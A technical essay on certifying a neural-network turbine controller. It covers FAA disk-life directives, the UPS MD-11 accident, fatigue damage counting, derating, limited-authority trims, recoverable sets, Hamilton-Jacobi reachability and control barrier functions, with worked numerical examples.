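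In a directive for the PW1100G and a related model, the FAA (2024) concluded that the affected parts could fail "significantly earlier than previously determined". It ordered their replacement at 7,000 cycles in the lower-thrust versions of the engine and at 5,000 in the higher-thrust versions, with ultrasonic inspections of certain turbine hubs at least every 3,800 or 2,800 cycles. Parts already past the replacement limit had to be removed within another 100 flights, or about a month. The FAA estimated that 430 engines on US-registered aircraft were affected, and that 408 of them needed a new seventh-stage compressor rotor.

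The FAA had to withdraw an earlier proposal for new limits after Pratt & Whitney reported a mistake that would have left some hubs in service significantly too long. The agency called the 2024 directive an interim action because the manufacturer was still investigating.

The inspections have since spread to other engine families. The FAA cited the same rotor failure when it issued *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Engines* (2026) for the PW2000 series and its military version. Another directive (FAA, 2026) requires repeated ultrasonic inspections of disks, hubs and seals in seven PW4000 models.

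The two sets of limits are relevant to a learned controller because a part's approved life depends on how the engine runs as well as on the metal. The same part gets 2,000 fewer cycles in an engine that delivers more thrust.

### An inspection that came too late

Aircraft makers give some structural parts an inspection threshold instead of a fixed retirement age. Operators begin detailed inspections when a part reaches this set number of cycles, which depends on a fatigue calculation much as an approved life does.

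On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. Three crew and twelve people on the ground died. Two lugs and a bearing had attached the rear of the engine's mounting structure to the wing. Both lugs had broken, and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports fatigue over about 75 percent of the fracture surface in the bearing's outer ring.

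Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes the evidence from a two-day NTSB hearing. The original threshold for detailed inspection of the lugs was 19,900 cycles. In 2014, Boeing applied to raise it to 29,260 based on a calculated fatigue life, and the FAA agreed. But in 2007, a repair company had found a cracked lug and a broken bearing ring on another MD-11 with only 6,058 cycles. Boeing had decided this was not a safety issue, partly because it believed one lug would hold if the other failed. An FAA adviser testified that the lug crack never entered the process for reviewing safety problems in service.

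The accident aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*. Under the old threshold, the detailed inspection would have come due at 19,900 cycles, about 1,100 before the crash. Under the new one, it was still more than 8,000 cycles away. Whether the earlier inspection would have found a crack depends on how fast the damage grew, so we can't assume the extension caused the accident. Even so, a threshold almost five times the age at which a lug had already cracked is hard to defend.

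Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that UPS never adopted the detailed bearing inspections that Boeing had recommended. UPS blames Boeing's assurance that a failed bearing would not endanger the aircraft, and Boeing has acknowledged misjudging the risk.

### How a controller uses up life inside its limits

None of these failures started with the engine's control system, but a controller can change the loads on a disk in ways the flight profile may not show. A profile specifies how much power the engine must deliver and when. Two controllers can both follow it and still stress the disk differently while the power is changing. For example, one might open the fuel valve faster, which heats the rim more while the centre is still cold, or overshoot its target speed, which increases the outward force on the disk.

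This force grows with the square of speed. Suppose the example turbine peaked at 100 percent speed in each flight under its old controller and peaks at 102.5 percent under a new network. The stress range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, rises by about 5 percent (1.025² ≈ 1.05) if heating effects grow in proportion. The rotor still stays well below its 105 percent limit, and below the 102.7 percent at which a trip could act by mistake.

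Fatigue life falls steeply as the stress range grows. As an illustration, assume that life is proportional to the stress range to the power −8. The approved life for the new network should then be

20,000 × 1.05⁻⁸ ≈ 13,500 cycles.

Finding the life left in a disk that has already run under the old controller needs a way to add up different kinds of cycle. The usual one is Miner's rule. If a disk would last *N* cycles of a certain kind, each such cycle uses up 1/*N* of its life. With *n*₁ cycles of one kind, *n*₂ of another, and so on, the total damage is

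D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

and the disk retires when *D* reaches 1.

After 10,000 flights under the old controller, *D* is 10,000/20,000, or 0.5. The remaining half of the part's life allows 0.5 × 13,500, or about 6,800, more flights under the new controller, instead of the 10,000 in the maintenance records. Subtracting 10,000 from 13,500 would leave only 3,500, which is too pessimistic because it counts the past flights as if they had caused damage at the new rate.

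Partial cycles also cause damage. If the network sharply cuts and then restores the fuel three times in each flight, and the stress range of each dip is 60 percent of the full range, each dip does 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent, of the damage of a full cycle. The three dips together add about 5 percent. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Controller behaviour | Damage per flight, relative to the old controller | Life of a new disk (flights) | Flights left after 10,000 under the old controller |
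|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 1.00 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Three added partial cycles | 1.05 | 19,000 | 9,500 |
| Full stress range 5 percent larger | 1.48 | 13,500 | 6,800 |
| Both changes | 1.53 | 13,100 | 6,500 |

If nobody notices the 5 percent change, the operator will keep counting one cycle per flight and retire the disk at 20,000, when *D* is about 1.24. *D* = 1 marks a small crack in a very weak disk, so a disk at 1.24 has not necessarily burst. With the scatter assumed earlier, the chance that a disk has cracked by retirement rises from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 130. The reserve for hidden flaws also shrinks, from 3,000 cycles to about 2,600 if the crack growth rate rises with the cube of the stress range, a plausible exponent for metals.

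The size of the stress swings matters far more than their number. Three dips at 80 percent of the full range would add 50 percent to the damage, ten times as much as three dips at 60 percent. A network that sends 20 commands a second could raise and lower the fuel flow 72,000 times in a two-hour flight. Even if each of these swings covered 10 percent of the full stress range, which is surely an overestimate because the disk can't heat and cool that fast, together they would do less than 0.1 percent of the damage of one full cycle. Such jitter might wear out the fuel valve or shake the blades, but it would hardly affect the disk's low-cycle fatigue.

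### Where Miner's rule goes wrong

The results depend heavily on the exponent, and no single value is always cautious. With an exponent of 5 instead of 8, the 5 percent larger range does 28 percent more damage instead of 48 percent, but the three partial cycles add 23 percent instead of 5, because a lower exponent gives small cycles more weight. An engineer who picks a high exponent to avoid underestimating damage from overshoots will therefore underestimate damage from partial cycles. Fatigue tests at several stress ranges, including the smaller ones, are a better basis for choosing the exponent than a guess.

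Miner's rule also ignores the order of the cycles. A few large cycles can start damage that later small cycles continue, even though those small cycles would have done almost nothing to undamaged metal. In other cases, a large load leaves the metal around a crack in compression, which slows the crack's growth. In tests with mixed loads, parts therefore often fail when the sum is well above or below 1.

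Another weakness of the simple power law is that it includes only the range of stress, not its average. A dip from full power takes the disk from 100 percent of its peak stress down to 40 percent and back. A gentle start from rest to 60 percent has the same range, but its average stress is lower and it normally does less damage. The law also omits time at high temperature. A hot disk under steady load slowly stretches (creep), so two flights with identical cycles can do different damage if one stays at full power for longer. The FAA circular requires the life model to account for hold times, creep, vibration and cumulative damage, but does not prescribe Miner's rule or any other formula for adding up the damage.

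When two controllers are compared on the same disk, some of these errors partly cancel because they affect both totals. They cancel least when the controllers produce different kinds of cycle, such as one with overshoots and one with long holds. A neural network may well differ from a conventional controller in this way.

### Counting what each disk has been through

Most life limits count the same amount of damage for every flight. Usage-based counting calculates the damage from how the engine was used on each flight. A recorder stores the engine's speed and temperature, and software estimates the stress at each critical point in a disk and splits the stress history into cycles. The common method for splitting it, rainflow counting, pairs each small swing in stress with its return and counts it separately from the larger swing around it. A flight from rest to full power and back, with one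 dip on the way, becomes one full cycle and one partial cycle. The software adds the damage from these cycles to that disk's record, which stays with the disk if a workshop moves it to another engine.

The existing rules contain simple versions of this. An engine on an emergency rating runs faster and hotter than normal, so the circular calls for a way to track such use and suggests adding a fixed number of cycles to the part's record each time. The 2024 powder-metal directive provides a calculation for parts that have run in both the lower-thrust and higher-thrust versions of the engine.

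This method suits learned controllers because nobody has to explain the network's weights. The damage calculation uses measured speed and temperature, whichever version of the network produced them. If a new version puts more stress on the disk, the calculated damage accumulates faster, and maintenance staff can see the change after a few dozen flights.

However, the count is only as accurate as the stress model behind it. A temperature sensor that reads low makes every flight look gentler than it was. A recorder that samples too slowly misses the peaks, and gaps in the record must be filled with pessimistic estimates. The software also reports damage only after it has happened. For the example turbine, a cautious rule would retire the disk at 20,000 flights or when *D* reaches 1, whichever comes first. The count could then only shorten the disk's service life, so an error in the stress model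 could not keep the disk in service past its approved life.

### Controllers that save life

Engineers can also design a controller to reduce fatigue damage, an approach called life-extending control. Much of the thermal stress in a disk arises after a power increase, while the rim is hotter than the centre. Raising fuel flow more slowly, or pausing briefly partway, reduces this temperature difference. With the exponent of 8, a 3 percent smaller stress range would extend the disk's life from 20,000 cycles to about 25,500. However, the engine also responds more slowly, and an aircraft engine must still accelerate fast enough when a pilot abandons a landing.

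For a conventional controller, engineers can calculate the damage for several rates of fuel increase and choose one. With reinforcement learning, they would include fatigue damage in the formula that scores the network. This is difficult because the damage from a swing is not known until the swing is complete, which may be minutes after the command that caused it. The exponent is also so high that nearly all the penalty comes from a few large swings, so the algorithm gets little information from the rest of the run.

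Training also tends to exploit errors in the formula it optimises. If the damage model covers only the disk's central bore, training may produce a network that spares the bore but overloads the blade slots. The scoring formula therefore needs to include every critical location, and engineers should check the finished network with a separate stress model that is more detailed than the one used in training.

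Even if a controller extends a part's life, the part's cycle limit doesn't automatically rise. When the FAA was preparing the 2024 directive, the airline JetBlue pointed out that its engines used a modified climb setting that reduced stress, and requested additional cycles. The FAA declined to change the limits, but noted that operators could apply for an alternative with data showing it was acceptably safe. A manufacturer whose network put less stress on parts would probably get a similar answer. Until the FAA accepted its data, the example disk would still have to come out at 20,000 flights.

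## Running below the limit on purpose

Operators often choose to run a machine below its approved limit. JetBlue's modified climb setting was an example of derating, which means running a part or machine below its rated capability to gain margin or extend its life. Whoever derates something must decide what to reduce, by how much, and who may restore it. Spacecraft builders and airlines answered these questions long ago. Engineers could also derate a neural network by restricting what its commands can do, although the comparison with spacecraft and aircraft fails in some important ways.

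### Stress ratios for electronic parts

The manufacturer of an electronic part guarantees it up to a rating, such as a maximum voltage. NASA's *EEE Parts Derating*, which covers electrical, electronic and electromechanical parts, defines

stress ratio = applied stress / rated stress

and sets a typical maximum of 0.6 for the voltage on a capacitor. A capacitor rated at 50 volts may therefore carry 30. For semiconductor devices such as transistors, the maximum is 0.5 for power and 0.75 for voltage.

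The European space standard, ECSS's *Derating* (2021), explains why running below the limit works. Parts of the same type vary in strength, and so does the stress on them. Both can be drawn as bell curves, with failures occurring where the high end of the stress curve overlaps the low end of the strength curve. Derating reduces the overlap by moving the stress curve down. Rigorous selection of parts moves the strength curve up and makes strength less uncertain.

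ECSS also limits the temperature of the junction, the active region inside a chip. It must stay at or below 110 °C, or 40 °C below the manufacturer's maximum if that is lower, so a chip rated to 125 °C may run no hotter than 85 °C. Many parts rated to at least 150 °C may run at up to 125 °C if the designer has test reports that include evidence that the part will last for the mission. The US Navy's NAVSEA instead varies the limit with the environment. One class of microcircuit may reach 125 °C in a protected environment, 110 °C in a normal one and 100 °C in a severe one.

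Individual designers can't waive these rules. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2000) describes a practice in which engineers analyse the worst-case stress on every part, and a part that misses its derating requirement needs a formal project waiver. NASA has also been revising its rules. *NASA-STD-8739.11 Tutorial* (Majewicz, 2025) describes a standard with four assurance levels, based on EEE-INST-002, an older derating document that NASA last updated in 2003.

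ECSS warns that too much derating makes equipment larger, heavier and more expensive. It also sets a minimum current for some relays, requiring those rated above 5 amperes to switch more than 10 percent of their rated current.

### What 20 degrees is worth

Engineers often estimate the benefit of cooling with the Arrhenius relation, which chemists first used for reaction rates. In the form that Maghsoodloo gives in a set of university notes, the rate of a failure process is

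r = C e^(−Eₐ/kT)

where *C* is a constant for the process, *T* is the absolute temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The activation energy *Eₐ* is the energy needed to start the process. The larger it is, the more the rate depends on temperature.

Take an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and a junction that an engineer cools from 125 °C to 105 °C, or from 398.15 to 378.15 kelvins. *C* cancels when one rate is divided by the other, which leaves

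e^[(0.7 / 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/378.15 − 1/398.15)] ≈ e^1.08 ≈ 2.9.

The modelled process runs about 2.9 times slower. *Details of reliability calculations*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, uses the same activation energy to convert test hours at 125 °C into hours of service at 55 °C. The conversion factor is 77, so a 1,000-hour test represents nearly nine years of use.

The weak point in this calculation is the activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. Pecht (1993), in *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms*, objected to using one activation energy for a whole device, because each failure process has its own. Published values for electromigration alone, in which electric current gradually moves the metal in a chip's wiring, ranged from 0.24 to 2.56 electronvolts. The same 20 degrees of cooling slows a process by a factor of 1.6 if its activation energy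 is 0.3 electronvolts, and by a factor of 4.7 if it is 1.0.

Cooling can even do harm. Pecht gives −0.06 electronvolts for damage by hot electrons, which have enough energy to degrade a transistor. Because this value is negative, the relation predicts that cooling from 125 °C to 105 °C speeds up the damage by about 10 percent. A designer who assumes 0.7 electronvolts would keep cooling the chip and make it less reliable. Chips have changed a lot since 1993, but the objection still applies to any derating rule that assumes a single failure process.

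### Two ways to take off with less thrust

Full take-off thrust strains an engine, and a lightly loaded aeroplane on a long runway doesn't need it. *Reduced and Derated Takeoff Thrust (Power) Procedures* (1988), an FAA circular still listed as active, describes two ways to use less thrust. It uses "derated" more narrowly than electronics engineers do.

The flight manual has separate limitations and performance data for derated thrust, much as if the aeroplane had smaller engines. The lower thrust setting is then an operating limit for that take-off.

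To reduce take-off thrust, the crew calculates a lower setting by an approved simple method, usually the assumed temperature method. An engine produces less thrust in hot air. The crew looks up the highest temperature at which the aeroplane could still take off at its actual weight, then sets the thrust for that temperature. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, an aircraft weighing 147,000 pounds (about 67 tonnes) could take off at up to 35 °C, and setting the thrust for that temperature lowers the engine's low-pressure rotor speed from 99.9 to 96.4 percent. The lower setting is not an operating limit, and the pilot may select full take-off thrust at any point.

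Reduced thrust must be at least 75 percent of take-off thrust for the conditions on the day, or 75 percent of derated thrust if the crew starts from a derate. For example, with a derate to 90 percent, the minimum would be 67.5 percent of full thrust.

Whether the pilot can restore full thrust depends on how the take-off speeds were set. If one engine fails, the thrust of the other turns the aeroplane, and the rudder needs enough airspeed to hold it straight. When thrust is reduced from the full take-off rating, the take-off speeds must still be high enough for control at full thrust. For a derated take-off, they may be based on the lower thrust, so a sudden return to full thrust could overpower the rudder. The Flight Safety Foundation therefore says that going to full rated thrust is not an option with a fixed derate.

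The circular also forbids reduced thrust on runways with standing water, snow, slush or ice, and when the antiskid system is not working. The lower setting must not disable functions that normally work during take-off, such as the engine failure warning. Operators must periodically take off at full thrust, because an engine that never has to deliver it could deteriorate without anyone noticing. An approved maintenance or monitoring programme can lengthen the interval between these take-offs.

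### Temporary derating after a fault

Sometimes a fault reduces the margin, and the operator must run at a lower level until someone repairs the fault. The Federal Aviation Administration requires an engine's operating instructions to describe every alternate and backup control mode, with its limitations. If a fault changes the control mode, the instructions must also state how large any resulting change in thrust is and how long the change takes.

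Suppose the example turbine loses its better speed sensor and has to rely on one with an error of up to 0.9 points instead of 0.4 (all the turbine's numbers here are illustrative). With the electronics and drift errors unchanged, the combined error is

√(0.9² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.97.

The trip setpoint must then drop from 103.2 percent to about 102.8 percent (105 − 0.97 − 1.2). The remaining sensor may also read high, so the turbine has to stay below about 101.8 percent, instead of 102.7, to avoid a false trip. The certified limit is still 105 percent. Once technicians fit and calibrate a new sensor, the operator can restore the old values.

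The network's weights don't change when the sensor fails, so the network may keep commanding speeds that are now too high. Ordinary software outside the network therefore has to impose the lower speed limit.

Temporary derating can't justify running with a cracked disk. A lower speed isn't always safer, because it might match a natural vibration frequency of the blades. A temporary condition may also last longer than expected. If a spacecraft part has to work in a protective mode after a failure, the stress could continue for the rest of the mission, so ECSS requires the part to meet the normal derating rules in that mode under the worst failure case.

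### Giving a network limited authority

Electronics engineers can publish stress ratios because they have decades of test data and failure records. For part types without such records, ECSS tells designers to consult a specialist. Nobody has comparable records for neural networks that control turbines, so the scheme described here is a proposal, though each element has precedents.

Engineers can restrict the size of a network's commands, how fast they change, and the region of operation in which the network has any influence. For a first step, they could leave the conventional controller in charge of the turbine and let the network adjust its fuel command by up to 3 percent:

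fuel flow = conventional command × (1 + trim), with −0.03 ≤ trim ≤ 0.03.

If the conventional controller commands a flow of 2,000 kilograms an hour and the network would set it at 2,300, the valve delivers 2,060. Because the trim is a percentage of the conventional command, the network can't hold the valve open when the conventional controller closes it.

The 3 percent limit on the trim should be calculated. Suppose the conventional controller alone never lets the rotor exceed 101.2 percent, even during overshoots. The turbine has to stay below about 102.7 percent to avoid a false trip, which leaves 1.5 percentage points. If each extra 1 percent of fuel raises the speed by 0.4 points, with the conventional controller responding as usual, the largest acceptable trim is 1.5/0.4 = 3.75 percent. Rounding down to 3 percent gives a highest steady speed of 102.4 percent.

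A trim that swings back and forth could do more harm than a steady one. If fuel oscillations with a period of four seconds change the rotor's speed twice as much as a steady change of the same size, swings of 3 percent either way would move the speed by at least 2.4 points and trip the turbine. Limiting the trim's rate of change to 0.5 percent per second prevents this. The trim can then move only 1 point in each two-second half-cycle, for example from 2 to 3 percent. The average of 2.5 percent adds 1.0 point of speed and the oscillation adds 0.4, for a total of 1.4, just inside the 1.5 available. Engineers would still have to search for worse patterns in simulation, and do similar calculations for gas temperature and the risk of putting out the flame.

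This argument does not depend on the quality of the network, so the rotor would stay below the trip even if the weights were random. But the argument covers only the present state of the machine. Under the earlier assumptions, the disk would use up its fatigue life about 20 percent faster if the trim raised the peak speed by 1.2 points on every flight.

### Widening the authority in steps

Flight testers expand an aircraft's envelope gradually. In a test for flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing, they fly at a moderate speed, shake the structure and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They move to a higher speed only if the measurements match the predictions and that speed still looks safe.

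Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that NASA has flown a neural network in a research aircraft. *Design of safety monitor schemes for a fault tolerant flight control system* describes safety logic for such a programme. The aircraft switches from conventional to research control laws in normal conditions before the testers simulate failures of control surfaces. The logic checks flight conditions and the controller's performance at each change. NASA's network learned online, unlike the fixed one in the turbine, and the flight results were mixed. In some tests the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other and caused an oscillation. The flights are a precedent for the order of the steps, but they don't show that a network is ready for certification.

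A similar sequence for the turbine could look like this, again with illustrative numbers.

| Network's authority | Where it applies | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| None, commands only recorded | All normal running | Simulation and bench tests |
| 3 percent trim | Steady load | Calculation that no permitted trim can cause a trip, and no unexplained jumps in the recorded commands |
| 10 percent trim | Steady load and slow load changes | Speeds and temperatures at 3 percent match predictions, and the backup controller recovers from the worst states that a 10 percent error can cause |
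| Full control of fuel flow | Whole approved region | Evidence about the network's own behaviour across the region, and a monitor and backup that act in time |

Before each step, engineers should write down the results they expect and what would make them stop. During the 3 percent step, they can deliberately apply the full trim, or make it oscillate, and check that the rotor responds as calculated. This lets them test the response without waiting for the network to make a mistake. As with a NASA waiver, the network's developers should not be able to widen its authority on their own. Permission should cover only one version of the weights, so that a retrained network has to be approved again.

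The step from 3 to 10 percent needs a different kind of argument. A wrong trim of 10 percent could add 4 points to 101.2 percent, and the resulting 105.2 percent is above the certified limit. The overspeed trip should act before the rotor gets there, but an operator doesn't want to rely on the last line of defence for ordinary control errors. From this step on, safety depends on a backup controller taking over in time, the network being right, or both.

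### Smaller commands, same mistakes

Derating helps where harm grows smoothly with stress. Cooling a chip by a few degrees slows many failure processes a little, and cooling it further slows them more. Restricting a network's commands reduces the damage its mistakes can do to the turbine, but doesn't make the mistakes smaller or rarer. A network that outputs a command for 40 percent too much fuel on one input in 10,000 will still do so under a 3 percent limit.

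The limit also blocks good commands. If the network correctly commands a 20 percent cut in fuel, the limit allows only 3 percent, and the conventional controller has to make the rest of the cut. The trim is therefore safe only if the conventional controller can already run the turbine without the network.

Success at 3 percent is weak evidence for full control. With a small trim, the conventional controller largely determines the turbine's speeds and temperatures, and the network receives data only from those conditions. Under full control, the network's commands determine the conditions it encounters next, so a series of small errors could take the turbine into conditions that neither the training nor the earlier steps covered. Recording the commands the network would have given without the limit helps somewhat, because an engineer can check for dangerous ones, but can't observe how the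 turbine would have responded to them.

The limits also change how the machine responds to the network's commands. A network trained without a rate limit may respond to the slow trim by commanding more fuel, then command too little when the fuel catches up. Engineers should therefore train, or at least test, the network with the limits in place, and repeat the tests whenever they widen the limits, even if the weights stay the same.

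An operator may decide not to widen the limits. If a 3 percent trim already delivers most of the fuel saving, the remaining benefit may not justify giving up a safety argument that holds even when the network is wrong.

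## Defining the envelope of a learned controller

A network that can trim the fuel flow by only 3 percent can't push the example turbine into its trip, wherever it operates. Once the network has more authority, engineers have to state where it may operate, and they could mean any of four sets:

- The approved states are those that satisfy every operating limit, such as rotor speed no higher than 105 percent.
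- The operational design domain consists of the conditions (inputs, environment and machine configuration) for which engineers developed the network and an authority approved it.
- The training region consists of the conditions that the training data cover densely.
- The recoverable set consists of the states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine inside its limits.

A state can lie in one of these sets and outside another. All the turbine's numbers in this section are illustrative.

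| State of the turbine | Approved states | Operational design domain | Training region | Recoverable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent speed, steady, air at 20 °C | In | In | In | In |
| 102 percent, gaining 4 points a second, 20 °C | In | In | In | Out |
| 95 percent, steady, −15 °C | In | Out | Out | In |
| 80 percent, steady, 38 °C | In | In | Out | In |
| 106 percent, in simulation only | Out | In | In | Out |

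A turbine at 102 percent speed and gaining 4 percentage points a second is within every limit, and the training data may include many such moments, but the backup can no longer keep the rotor from reaching the trip speed. At −15 °C, the turbine is allowed to run but the network is not allowed to control it, so the backup has to work in a wider range of conditions than the network. The network is allowed to control the turbine at 80 percent speed on a hot day, but there is little training data for that state, so engineers would have to collect more or narrow the operational design domain. They might include 106 percent speed in the training data so that the network learns to cut fuel there, even though that speed is forbidden in service.

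### The recoverable set of the turbine

The safe set described earlier belongs to one particular controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a set control invariant, or viable, if at least one permitted controller can make it safe. Let *x* be the machine's state and *U* the commands that the hardware allows. A set *R* of approved states is recoverable if some control law *u*(*x*), with values in *U*, keeps *x* in *R* forever whenever it starts there. The largest such set is the viability kernel, outside which no controller can prevent a violation. A particular backup controller usually recovers the machine from a smaller set. This smaller set is the relevant one because the turbine will have that backup, not an ideal one.

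Their example is a spacecraft that approaches an obstacle and can brake at no more than 1 unit of acceleration. At distance *d*, it can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). With braking of 1 metre per second squared, it may approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 50 metres away. The turbine follows nearly the same equations, with rotor speed in place of position and rotor acceleration in place of speed, but it also has a delay.

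Let *N* be rotor speed in percent and *a* its acceleration in percent per second. A time *T* passes between the decision to use the backup and the response of the fuel valve, and the rotor gains *aT* in that time. The backup then lowers the acceleration at a rate *b* until it reaches zero, which takes *a*/*b* seconds. The average acceleration during this period is *a*/2, so the rotor gains another *a*²/(2*b*). The predicted peak is

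N + aT + a²/(2b),

and it must stay below the trip setpoint of 103.2 percent. *N* is the speed as the trip measures it, so an error in that sensor shifts both sides of the comparison equally.

Suppose *T* is 0.1 second, which is two of the network's 50-millisecond steps, and *b* is 4 percent per second squared. The last column of the table gives the speed, rounded down, at which the predicted peak just reaches the setpoint.

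| Acceleration *a* (percent per second) | Gain during the delay | Gain while the backup acts | Highest *N* (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 103.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 102.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 102.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 100.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 94.4 |

Doubling the acceleration *a* from 2 to 4 quadruples the speed the turbine gains while the backup acts. The state at 102 percent in the earlier table is therefore not recoverable, because with *a* = 4 the turbine had to be at or below 100.8 percent.

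The last row represents a sudden loss of the whole load with the fuel valve wide open. If this happens at 100 percent speed, the backup can't keep the rotor below the trip. It would have to lower the acceleration at more than 13 percent per second squared, over three times as fast as it can. The overspeed trip, whose setpoint allows for this rate, has to shut the turbine down instead. Engineers should record such events so that nobody assumes the backup covers them.

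The formula also assumes that the backup can hold the rotor steady, or slow it down, once the acceleration reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "backup set" for a safe place to end up. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so it might circle in clear air. For the turbine, the backup set could be steady running at reduced speed. If the load keeps falling after the first recovery, the rotor may start to accelerate again, and a calculation that ends at the first peak would miss this.

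### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The turbine has a simple formula because the calculation uses only two state variables. A realistic model would add gas temperature, fuel valve position, compressor pressure and metal temperature, so engineers would need a numerical method.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns every state *x* a number *V*(*x*), the worst violation that will occur under the best possible control from that state onward. If *V* is zero or negative, the controller can avoid a violation. For the turbine, let *g*(*x*) = *N* − 103.2 be the amount by which the current speed *N* exceeds the trip setpoint. Without the delay, the best control from 101 percent and an acceleration of 4 gives a peak of 103 percent, so *V* is −0.2. With the delay of a tenth of a second, the peak is 103.4 percent and *V* is +0.2, so the state is outside the recoverable set.

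To calculate *V* in general, engineers can divide the state space into a grid and start with *V* = *g* at each point. They then update every point repeatedly:

new V(x) = max { g(x), minimum over u in U of old V(x′) },

where *x′* is the state one time step later under the command *u*. The minimum finds the best command. The maximum ensures that a violation now still counts, even if the controller could correct it later. When the values stop changing, the points with *V* ≤ 0 form the recoverable set.

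With 100 grid points per variable, each added variable multiplies the computation by 100. Two variables need 10,000 values, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion. At four bytes each, a trillion values take up 4 terabytes, and the computer has to update them many times for many possible commands.

One way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate *V*. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach. The approximation may be wrong, so a verifier has to prove that every state where *V* ≤ 0 satisfies the limits, and that the next state under the backup controller also has *V* ≤ 0. This verification is NP-hard, so in practice the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

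Earlier methods searched near known points for states that break these conditions, and could miss failures elsewhere. Clement and colleagues use randomised decision trees to map whole regions where the conditions appear to fail. They sample states from these regions, check each one exactly, and retrain *V* on the real failures. A separate exact solver still has to provide the proof. On their benchmarks, they report faster certification and generally larger certified regions. A small autonomous race car also stayed within its constraints on a real track. The results suggest that grids need not limit the number of variables, but the underlying difficulty of verification remains.

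### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h*(*x*) is, like a barrier certificate, positive inside a set and zero on its edge, but it restricts the command instead of assuming a fixed controller. Under suitable assumptions, according to a theorem by Nagumo that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the system stays in the set if *h* is not decreasing anywhere on the edge. A computer-controlled machine could cross the edge between two commands, so engineers usually impose a condition that begins to act earlier:

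∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ −γh(x).

*F*(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which each state variable changes when the state is *x* and the command is *u*. The gradient ∇*h*(*x*) lists how much *h* changes per unit change in each variable, so the product on the left is the rate of change of *h*. The constant *γ* is positive and has units of 1 per second. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far from the edge, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all once the state reaches it. The function *h* is valid only if every state in the set has at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition.

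For the turbine, let *N* and *a* now be the predicted speed and acceleration at the end of the 0.1-second delay. While the rotor is accelerating, a suitable function is

h = 103.2 − N − a²/(2b).

If *u* is the rate at which the controller changes the acceleration, then *h* changes at the rate −*a* − (*a*/*b*)*u*, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ b(γh/a − 1).

Suppose *γ* = 1 per second and *a* = 2. If the rotor is now at 100.5 percent, it will be at 100.7 percent after the delay, so *h* is 2 and *u* may be at most 0. The network may keep the rotor accelerating but not increase the acceleration. If the rotor is now at 102.0 percent, *h* is 0.5 and the network must lower the acceleration at a rate of at least 3. At 102.5 percent, *h* is 0 and the required rate is 4, which is the backup's maximum. The required rate never exceeds 4 inside the set, so the backup can always meet it.

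Checking the condition takes very little computation, even with many variables, but finding *h* takes much more. If polynomials describe the machine's motion, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for *h* automatically, though Hobbs and colleagues describe the computation required as moderate to high. The method tries to write certain expressions as sums of squares, which would prove they can't be negative. For an expression of degree four, it works with a matrix of at least 6 rows for two variables, 28 for six and 66 for ten. As variables are added, the solving time rises much faster than the number of rows, but much more slowly than the size of a grid.

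The set it finds may be unnecessarily small. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with two variables, each of which must stay between −1 and 1. The permitted region is a square, and they find an ellipse inside it that the system can't leave under a given control law. The ellipse covers about 69 percent of the square. Part of the remaining area is also safe, but a controller restricted to the ellipse could not use it.

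When the backup is fixed, another method requires less computation. A computer on the machine can simulate the backup from the current state and check that the path stays within the limits and ends in a known backup set. The formula for the rotor's peak is such a simulation, solved by hand. The amount of computation grows fairly modestly with the number of variables, but the prediction depends more on the model's accuracy as the simulated path gets longer.

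### How model error shrinks the recoverable set

As with barrier certificates, these results hold only for the model. Clement and colleagues, for example, assume in their proof that their learned model of the system under backup control exactly matches the real system at every state in the certified set. No turbine model is that accurate, so engineers have to allow for the largest errors they expect.

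In the turbine example, a worn valve could lengthen the delay or weaken the backup's response. The acceleration is also uncertain, because the software must estimate it from small changes in measured speed and because the network may still be adding fuel during the delay. The table gives the highest permitted speed, rounded down, under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest *N* when the estimated *a* is 2 | Highest *N* when the estimated *a* is 4 |
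|---|---|---|
| The model is exact | 102.5 | 100.8 |
| The delay is 0.15 second | 102.4 | 100.6 |
| The backup lowers acceleration at a rate of only 3 | 102.3 | 100.1 |
| True acceleration is 0.5 above the estimate | 102.1 | 100.2 |
| All three errors occur together | 101.7 | 99.1 |

At an estimated acceleration of 4, the three errors together lower the boundary by about 1.65 points, compared with 1.45 points when their separate effects are added. The longer delay and the weaker backup both have a larger effect when the rotor accelerates faster than expected. Engineers who test one error at a time and add the effects would therefore set the boundary slightly too high.

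Engineers can include uncertainty in a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation by assuming the worst permitted disturbance at every step, after the controller has chosen its best command. The result is a robust set of states, and the controller can keep the system inside it despite any error within the stated bounds. The bounds still need evidence. If the delay can reach 0.2 second on a cold morning, a proof that assumes at most 0.15 second does not apply.

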